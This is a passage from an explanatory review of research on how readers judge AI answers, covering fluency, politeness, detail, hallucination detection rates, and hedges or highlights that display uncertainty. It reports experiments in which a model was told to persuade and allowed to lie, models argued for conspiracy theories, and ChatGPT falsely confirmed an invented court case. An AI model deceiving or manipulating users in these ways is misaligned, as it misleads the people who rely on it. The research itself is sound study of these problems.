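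A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper raised a different problem, which is that the answer depends on which statements are counted. The reviewer supposed that only one in a thousand possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements and one in a thousand false ones are fluent. A fluent statement would then have only a 25% chance of being true, so fluency would fail the coin-toss standard. But it would still be an excellent cue for sorting claims, because it raises the chance of truth from 0.1% to 25%.

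If people learn to associate ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this in 2007 by training people on statements with known answers, such as "A day has 24 h." For some participants, all the true statements were in easy-to-read colours, while for others every statement in those colours was false. The second group then judged unfamiliar statements true more often when they were hard to read. The colour training also led people to judge repeated statements true less often than new ones, though later experiments found that people's trust in repeated statements is harder to reverse.

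This suggests that people who often check AI answers could learn to stop trusting smooth prose. But Unkelbach's participants had a clear pattern to learn from, since every easy-to-read statement was false. When a chatbot's right and wrong answers are equally smooth, its users can learn at most that smoothness is unrelated to accuracy, and they learn only from the errors they discover.

People's beliefs about a source may matter too. Ian Skurnik and colleagues found in 2000 that people who thought most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. A reader who already distrusts chatbots might therefore find a very fluent answer suspicious.

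Ease of reading also has more influence when readers don't expect it. Jochim Hansen and colleagues found in 2008 that easy-to-read statements seemed especially true when they followed several harder ones. AI text tends to be easy to read throughout, so the effect may be weak within a single answer and stronger when someone compares a chatbot's answer with a colleague's rough notes.

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues use the name "fluency heuristic" for a different rule. When a person recognises two things, the rule is to assume that the one that comes to mind faster is larger or more important. Someone who recalls San Diego faster than San Antonio would guess that San Diego has more people. Experiments on that rule measure how quickly people remember things, so they can't show whether readable text seems truer.

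### The Lord of the Rings experiment

In a study that Radboud University publicised in November 2026, communication researchers had fans of *The Lord of the Rings* read dialogues with a chatbot that varied in how fluent it was and whether it hallucinated. The researchers screened participants for knowledge of the books or films, so participants were more likely than most people to notice mistakes. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, participants rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

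This is a more direct test than coloured text, but the result is easy to overread. If eloquence and accuracy each add a fixed amount to a chatbot's rating, then

rating of the eloquent, wrong chatbot = base + gain from eloquence

rating of the curt, accurate chatbot = base + gain from accuracy

Equal ratings mean that eloquence and accuracy raised the rating by the same amount, but that amount could be large or close to zero. If the fans missed most of the errors, accuracy would have added little to the rating, and a slight preference for eloquence would have matched it. To measure each effect separately, researchers have to compare the eloquent, accurate chatbot with the curt, accurate one, and the accurate chatbots with the wrong ones.

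People can also rate a chatbot highly without believing what it says. A Tolkien fan might enjoy a charming answer that says Gandalf carried the Ring to Mordor, and still know that it was Frodo. Curt answers are also usually shorter and less friendly than eloquent ones, so people may have disliked their manner rather than the difficulty of reading them.

An older experiment had a very similar result. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, describes a 2004 flight simulator study by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller. Participants trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation, and performed about as well with it. Later studies of whether politeness affects trust had mixed results, so the Radboud finding also needs to be replicated.

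Clear writing doesn't always make a source more credible. In another experiment, readers found text by a language model clearer and more engaging than text by people, but saw no difference in competence or trustworthiness.

### What comes with smooth prose

AI answers that are easy to read also tend to be long, polite, detailed and confidently worded. According to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024), researchers at Purdue University found misinformation in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, yet people tended to trust the answers because they were polite and well written. But 77% of the answers were also wordy, and a study of ordinary ChatGPT answers can't separate the effects of these qualities.

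In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. This fits the fluency heuristic, but people might check any text less carefully when tasks are dense, and the study didn't test the same errors in rougher prose.

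Pak and colleagues varied a chatbot's politeness while changing little else. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard questions with a polite chatbot, a neutral one or no help, and made the chatbot answer nine questions wrong. Students with the polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting its wrong answers, and also more reluctant to accept its answers in general.

These are separate results. Psychologists measure how well people detect errors with

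sensitivity = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A student who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones scores about 1.1. So does one who rejects 70% and 28%, who is more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong. Politeness seems to have made the students both more suspicious and slightly better at telling the difference.

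Something besides politeness may have helped the students, however. The polite answers were 8 to 10 words longer on average. In one example, the chatbot falsely says that an Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni designed Hearst Castle, and only the polite version ends by suggesting "polite further inquiry". That suggestion hints at doubt, and the students may have been responding to it. In any case, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a pleasant manner always makes people accept errors.

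The earlier experiment with a Google search button next to a chatbot found that a warm style affected overreliance indirectly, by making people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Liao and Sundar also found that people considered a chattier health assistant more credible, and McVerry reports that this held even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". A chatty answer may be easier to read as well as friendlier, so neither result separates the effect of warmth from that of fluency.

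Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer. An older experiment suggests that this depends on how much readers care. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam, some strong and some weak. Students who thought the exam wouldn't affect them were more persuaded by nine arguments, even weak ones. Students who thought they might have to sit it paid more attention to whether the arguments were good. Length may therefore sway a reviewer with something at stake less than a casual reader.

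Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied explanations of a program's energy forecasts, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as the readers. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks but did raise confidence, and a placebo test suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. In the first task, though, adding an explanation to the full data raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which could be chance. The results also may not apply to people, since the readers were language models.

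Stated confidence is the clearest case of a single quality that changes what people do. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the gap in reliance between the most and least confident phrases was far bigger than any experiment has found for ease of reading.

In mock-trial experiments that Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989, jurors tended to find a witness more believable if the witness remembered trivial details, such as exactly what a customer had bought, instead of just "a few store items". The details added only a few words, so length can't explain much of the difference. Most readers in a study by Bower and colleagues also responded to detail, even when it was false.

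Detail may explain more of AI's persuasive power than style does. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. The models could shift people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and participants trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy.

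Costello and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models persuade people by supplying large amounts of relevant evidence. Their own study fits that explanation, because the model's arguments for conspiracies became much less persuasive when they told it to use only accurate information. The instruction removed false evidence but probably left the prose about as smooth, so smoothness can't have been the main reason the arguments persuaded people. But they didn't measure how easy the arguments were to read, and a model restricted to the truth may also have argued less forcefully.

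### How much fluency explains

No experiment has measured what share of accepted AI errors is due to ease of reading, but the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of the scale. Adding an explanation to the fictional AI's wrong answers raised agreement with them by only about 5 percentage points, or about 9 when the answers also had links. Fluency probably caused just part of that increase, since the explanations also added length and detail.

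This isn't a strict upper limit, because agreement with wrong answers was already high without an explanation and so had less room to rise, and because a short answer can also be fluent. But judging by the figures, most participants who accepted a wrong answer would probably have done so without polished prose. Smooth writing probably matters more because it makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart than because it persuades people.

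In a better experiment, researchers would write a smooth and an awkward version of each claim in a set of true and false ones. Both versions would contain the same facts, have the same length and express the same certainty. The awkward version might use rarer words and a less helpful sentence order, but no spelling mistakes, since those could make the author look careless. Before the main test, the researchers would check that readers find the awkward version harder to read. They could then vary warmth, politeness and detail separately.

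If smooth wording has as small an effect as colour (*d* = 0.13), researchers would need about 930 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They could use fewer people by showing everyone both wordings, but the contrast might exaggerate the effect, so they should also test people who see only one.

The results for true and false claims would need separate analysis, because making readers more likely to accept both isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose smooth wording makes readers 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, readers accept on average 4.5 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones. They are worse off only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a legal citation or a drug dose, but it is unlikely for a film recommendation.

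## Whether people notice wrong AI answers

Persuasive wrong answers matter less when people catch them. Some researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and ask them to rate the accuracy of each. Others give people a task and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, then record whether they take the advice. People who are asked to rate accuracy can tell that some answers may be false, so they probably examine them more closely than they would in everyday use.

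### Small and large inventions

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the US to each rate the accuracy of 18 ChatGPT answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Six answers were true. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to add a small invention to another six and a large one to the remaining six. In one example, the true answer says a colour is white, the version with a small invention says it is a "pale violet hue", and the version with a large one says it is neon green and that the world's space agencies keep this a closely guarded secret.

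The researchers counted a false answer as caught if a participant rated it 1 or 2. Someone clicking at random would catch 40% of false answers. Participants caught 53% of the large inventions and 29% of the small ones.

The 29% is below chance mostly because participants tended to trust the answers. They also rated 72% of the true answers 4 or 5, where random clicking would again give 40%. Their average ratings were 3.99 for true answers, 3.21 for small inventions and 2.43 for large ones. They did sense a difference, but not enough of one to call most of the small inventions inaccurate.

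Half the participants saw a notice under every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information. They caught 32% of the small inventions and 57% of the large ones, while people who saw no notice caught 25% and 48%. The notice didn't lower ratings of the true answers. It seems to have made people use what they already knew, since it didn't identify particular errors. It may work less well in ordinary use, where people have seen the same notice hundreds of times and far fewer answers are false than the two thirds in this study.

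In *Catch Me if You Search*, a follow-up by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), 560 participants rated the accuracy of answers from newer models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1). Some saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results for each question, and some had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it. The table gives their average ratings.

| What participants had | True answers | Small inventions | Large inventions |
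|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated small inventions only 0.32 points below true answers. Searching roughly doubled the gap. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, but people who saw these results still rated small inventions above the midpoint of the scale. People who ran their own search were the most confident in their ratings.

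### Medical answers

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues compared people with and without medical training. They had GPT-3.5 write plausible but false answers to health questions, such as that pneumonia is caused mainly by cold air and dairy products. They mixed these with correct answers and gave 500 answers from the mix to 30 people with a degree in health or medicine, 30 people without one, and several language models.

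About 74% of the answers in the full collection were false, so someone who called every answer false would be right about that often. The experts were right 81%, 73% and 59% of the time on the three sets of questions. By accuracy alone, they would barely beat that person on one set and lose on another.

A fairer measure is the share of false answers people flagged minus the share of correct answers they flagged. This is the same gap, w − r, used to measure the value of hedges, and it is zero for someone who flags everything. Agarwal and colleagues report the average of the success rates on false and correct answers. Doubling that average and subtracting 100% gives the gap, shown here in percentage points.

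| Questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by medical experts from health articles | 68 | 50 | 34 |
| From the public, about medication | 46 | 22 | 28 |
| From the public, long and detailed | 16 | 8 | 6 |

Training helped on all three sets, but even the experts did poorly on the last. Its questions averaged 42 words, often included details of the person's life, and are probably the closest to what patients type into a chatbot.

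Some of the experts' advantage came from checking. Asked how they had spotted false answers, they said they had looked things up on medical websites as well as using their own knowledge. The paper separately reports almost perfect agreement between the experts and the answer labels, which is hard to reconcile with 59% accuracy, so the scores should be read with some caution. The models are also old, so the last column is weak evidence of what a current model could catch.

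### Taking wrong advice

People solving a problem may not rate the AI's answer at all. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot that was secretly set up to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others.

People without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They opened it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a gap of only 13 points. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

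Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their larger claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but results from seven trick problems aren't enough to establish that.

The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and the group without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong, so some participants who "followed" the bad advice would have given the same answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better estimate of the harm. Good advice raised accuracy by 25 points and bad advice lowered it by 14, so if people used this chatbot in the same way, it would raise the overall score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

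In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after every problem whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who got neither money nor feedback, and they followed slightly more of its right ones. The gap between the share of right answers followed and the share of wrong answers followed was 34 points for them and about 8 for the others. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

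### Learning that an adviser is bad

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that feedback may well explain much of this. In one of its experiments, 420 students answered two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then got an AI's advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always argued against that answer.

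The table shows how often the AI talked students out of that correct answer in conversation.

| Feedback after each question | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became much warier of the bad adviser. Those who got no feedback trusted it about as much as the good one, even after it had given four wrong answers in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

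Other students saw only a single line naming the AI's recommended answer. Of these students, 17% changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the AI. This comparison comes closer than most experiments to testing what the AI's prose adds, but a conversation also supplies arguments and replies to objections, so style can't explain the whole difference. The researchers had also told the AI to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to lie. An ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake would probably change fewer minds.

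### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A wrong answer can do harm by leading people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, because the model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could leave any question unanswered.

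In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. In another experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. Some of the people with AI must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

The researchers then tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The first time, the researchers explained this only at the start, and it had no clear effect on how often people declined. In the next experiment, they repeated the rule beside every question, with these results. (The last column is what remains after the other two.)

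| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Paying people with AI made them decline to answer more often, get more answers right and consult the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still did far worse than people without AI. At these rates, a person answering six questions would lose about 36 cents on average with AI and about 3 cents without it.

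In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages, and the results were much the same. Without payment, people declined to answer 35% of the questions when they saw no AI answer and 1% when they saw one.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the result, because the advice was nearly always wrong. The AI was indeed unreliable on these questions, but the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked ones it would fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to try its answer, especially when a wrong guess carries no penalty. The losses in the paid groups are better evidence of misplaced trust.

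The experiments also can't show that the AI's assured tone caused the effect, because they varied whether people had access to an AI, not how it sounded. A hesitant or badly written answer might have had the same effect, since any answer gives people something to submit.

Gaps matter to anyone who reviews other people's work, because they were the best error cue in the human experiments. In the unpaid groups in the table, people without AI declined 44% of the questions they didn't get right, almost exactly the share that the adults at Tilburg University declined. People with AI declined 2%. An editor may therefore no longer see "date to come" in the margin of a colleague's draft, even if the colleague wrote every sentence and only asked a chatbot for the dates.

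### Noticing what is missing

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because nothing on the page is wrong. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event, and could ask an AI for a plan. The researchers had secretly deleted one key step from each AI plan.

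People included the missing step in 30% of the plans they made without the AI and 15% of those they made with it. Plans made with the AI were fuller overall, covering 55% of the points in a reference answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. A reviewer might well prefer the fuller plan and not notice that it lacked the step.

Participants chose whether to take the advice, and those who declined were more confident planners, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers used the same language model to write the advice and to score the plans. Even so, people who read a long and sensible list seem to have spent little time considering what it left out.

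### Physicians and lawyers

Professionals know more than most participants in these studies and have more to lose. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

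The physicians clearly didn't copy everything, or they would have scored much lower. But the planted errors still lowered their scores considerably, even though the physicians had recently learned about AI's mistakes and could consult other references.

An earlier experiment on mammograms suggests that experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that 27 radiologists had classified scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%. Each suggestion was only a category, with no explanation, so people can follow a wrong suggestion even without fluent prose to persuade them.

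The main evidence about lawyers comes from cases where they failed to notice errors. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, usually fictitious citations. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, and courts have since found more, including the Delaware brief. In an early and widely reported New York case in 2023, a lawyer became suspicious enough of one decision to ask ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT wrongly said it was.

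The database can't give a detection rate because it leaves out fabrications that the author caught before filing, those that nobody has caught yet, and filings in which AI made no mistakes. Many of the cases also involve people who represented themselves. The database does show that the person who files a document often misses an invented case that an opponent or a judge later finds. Fictitious cases are among the easiest AI errors to confirm, since a search for the citation finds nothing. A real case cited for something it doesn't say, like the one in the corrected Delaware brief, takes longer to expose and may be less likely to reach the database.

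### Who catches more

People are better at noticing wrong AI answers when they have something to compare them with. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students began with questions on which they had been very sure of their answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the final questions, where they had been least sure and most needed help, they were no more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Their ability to tell good advice from bad seems to have come from their own knowledge.

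Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short reasoning test did better when the chatbot was wrong, and that people with more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often.

Users also say they adjust their trust to the situation. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, using mostly open-ended questions. About two thirds of the users said they had come across hallucinations. Roughly half said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, and 31% said they had lost a lot of it. Some said they trusted a chatbot fully when a mistake wouldn't matter and less when it would. One relied on it for everyday questions and purchases, but never for important questions on unfamiliar subjects.

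That is a sensible policy, and the effect of payment in the experiments suggests people follow it to some extent. But a survey can record only the errors people noticed. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

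### Why the detection rates don't compare

The shares of AI errors that people caught in these studies, such as 20%, 29% and 53%, depend too heavily on which errors the researchers chose to serve as general detection rates. Participants in the 2024 study by Nahar and colleagues caught 53% of large inventions and 29% of small ones. If the study had used only large inventions, such as a neon green sun or a secret space agency, the same readers would have caught 53% overall. With an equal mix of large and small inventions, they would have caught 41%.

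The share of answers that are wrong matters too. Suppose a reader flags 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, regardless of what share of the answers is wrong.

| Test | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 18 answers are wrong | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 5 of 100 answers are wrong | 50% | 79% | 12% |

When errors are rare, the same reader gets a higher overall score, but seven out of eight flags are false alarms. A busy reviewer might soon stop checking the flags. The table's figures also hold only if people look equally hard in both tests, which they may not.

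Studies also differ in what they count as noticing. Nahar and colleagues counted a low rating, Shaw and Nave counted a different final answer, and Colombatto and colleagues counted restoring a missing step. A person who doubts an answer but uses it because they have no better one would count as noticing in a study that measures ratings, but not in one that measures final answers.

To make the results comparable, researchers would have to report how often people reject right answers as well as wrong ones, with separate figures for obvious and subtle errors. They would also need to test people on errors that models make in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues used genuine model errors, but on questions chosen because the model would get them wrong. In most of the other experiments, the researchers asked a model for false answers or planted the mistakes themselves, and these deliberate errors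 may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes when it is meant to answer correctly.

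## Whether showing doubt helps people catch errors

A display of doubt can make people accept fewer wrong answers, but it can also make them reject more right ones. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong. If rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one, as it does on a yes-or-no question, then

change in correct decisions = p × (drop in wrong answers accepted) − (1 − p) × (drop in right answers accepted)

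Suppose a warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers and 5 points less likely to accept right ones. If half the answers are wrong, people make 7.5 more correct decisions per 100 with the warning. If only 10% are wrong, they make 2.5 fewer. Most experiments on displayed doubt use an AI that is wrong about half the time, so a display that improves decisions in those experiments could worsen them with a more accurate model.

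### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people in the US judge real answers from three models. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right, without seeing the model's own confidence. The table gives AUROC scores for the people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
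|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly trusted the models too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers. The researchers chose questions with an even spread of model confidence, so the scores might differ for an everyday mix of questions.

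In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Some answers had no explanation, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Both scores are lower than those of people who read ordinary explanations, possibly because hedges unrelated to the model's confidence hid the few cues there were.

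The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, p. They chose two thresholds and kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit this rule:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

In these ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that ordinary words can convey a model's uncertainty to readers, although no one in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

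Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own choices on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across these experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

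### "I'm not sure, but"

Hedges are more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, which preceded the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges in half the answers, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

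People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw plain answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though people still accepted some. Since half the answers were wrong, acceptance of wrong answers must have fallen by more than acceptance of right ones. If the system were right 90% of the time, acceptance of wrong answers would have to fall by more than nine times as much as acceptance of right ones for people to get more questions right.

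The impersonal hedge had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance. Each group had only about 100 people, so these results don't prove that the impersonal hedge works less well.

By the earlier formula, these hedges shouldn't have helped anyone choose what to check, because the researchers put them on right and wrong answers alike, making w and r about equal. Most likely, the hedges prompted people to look for other evidence, which then showed them which answers were wrong. A preliminary experiment with citations fits this explanation. Hedging led people to check citations more often and made them less likely to accept an answer when its citation didn't match. It had little effect on acceptance when the citation did match.

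The exact wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested phrases that express intermediate levels of confidence. People relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 16% with "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But if a developer has a model use "I'm pretty sure" for answers with 80% confidence, many people may ignore those answers.

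### Highlighted words

Unlike a hedge at the start of a long answer, highlights on individual words can show which part is doubtful, provided they fall on the errors. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlights with 30 programmers. Each programmer tried to fix three short AI-written programs, with up to ten minutes for each.

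One program had no highlights. In another, the researchers highlighted tokens that the model had given a probability below about 0.69. In the third, they highlighted tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit. They identified these by asking other programmers to fix the same code and marking each token that at least four out of six changed.

| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens changed | Same tokens changed without highlights |
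|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – | – |
| Improbable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 65% | 47% |

Programmers finished faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, and the time limit affected many of the results.

One program was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added a stray zero to every result. The edit highlights marked only that zero, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return". The model could have written the code in other acceptable ways, just as it could begin an answer about Paris in several ways. One programmer ignored these highlights because there were so many that they became "noise".

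The edit highlights came from people who had already fixed the same programs, so the results show what nearly perfect highlights could do. A tool for new code would have to predict the edits. Programmers added fewer characters with these highlights than with none (an average of 92 versus 149), so the highlights don't seem to have caused many needless changes.

Even accurate highlights may encourage people to stop looking too soon. Deleting the stray zero made the tests pass but left a rarer bug. Three of nine programmers with edit highlights missed that bug, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Among those who missed it, the three with edit highlights submitted their code soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, but three people are too few to prove anything.

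Highlighting improbable words worked no better in prose. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in the answers or search the web. Some saw no display of doubt, and others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or improbable words shaded red. The table shows how often each group agreed with the AI, after statistical adjustment.

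| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Shading made people agree with the AI about 6 percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy therefore stayed about the same, but people accepted more errors. They may have assumed the unshaded words were reliable, though the experiment didn't test that. Some participants said the shading helped them decide what to check.

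People who saw the step scores clicked fewer links and searched the web less, yet they got about as many questions right as people who saw no scores.

### Less confidence but no better decisions

The simplest of these displays, a score for the whole answer, did worst. People who saw it were less confident in their own final answers, averaging 4.09 out of 5 compared with 4.25 for people who saw no score. But they did not accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, so the score did not make them usefully cautious.

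They accepted slightly more instead, so the drop in wrong answers accepted was 51.7 − 55.1, or −3.4 points. The drop in right answers accepted was 82.7 − 76.6, or 6.1 points. With half the answers wrong, the change in correct decisions per 100 is

0.5 × (−3.4) − 0.5 × 6.1 = −4.75

Villavicencio and colleagues separately estimate that overall accuracy fell 4 points, from 65.7% to 61.7%. Either estimate could be due to chance, so the score may not have made decisions worse. But there is no sign that it improved them, even though people felt less sure.

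The scores may be the problem. The researchers asked the model to state its own uncertainty, and they kept overconfident scores because current models produce them. They also chose questions to balance high and low uncertainty, and right and wrong answers. If a score is about as high on wrong answers as on right ones, it can't help people find the errors, even when a bar on the screen shows it clearly.

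### Several answers side by side

Two conflicting answers are harder to overlook than a score. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable but did better on questions about what they had read. The benefit was larger with two passages than with three.

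This shows that a contradiction can make people read more carefully. But the questions tested how well people understood the passages, not whether they worked out which country was right. Lee and colleagues also used only one topic, so their experiment can't give separate rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

In principle, a model's second answer can be a strong cue that its first was wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its second answer to each question has an 80% chance of being right whether or not the first was. On average, the second answers would contradict 16 of the 20 wrong first answers and 16 of the 80 right ones, so a reviewer who checked those 32 cases would find 16 errors. But if the model always repeats 12 of its 20 errors, a second answer can expose at most 8. The 12 repeated errors might also look more reliable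 because the two answers agree.

A related approach has one model argue both for and against a claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) reports that people relied too much on a model's explanation of why a claim was true or false when the explanation was wrong. Showing them both sides reduced this overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than with a search engine. Adding explanations to search results didn't help either. Two conflicting answers to the same question show that one is wrong, but two opposing arguments don't show which claims are doubtful, because a model can argue both sides of any claim.

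### Labels and percentages

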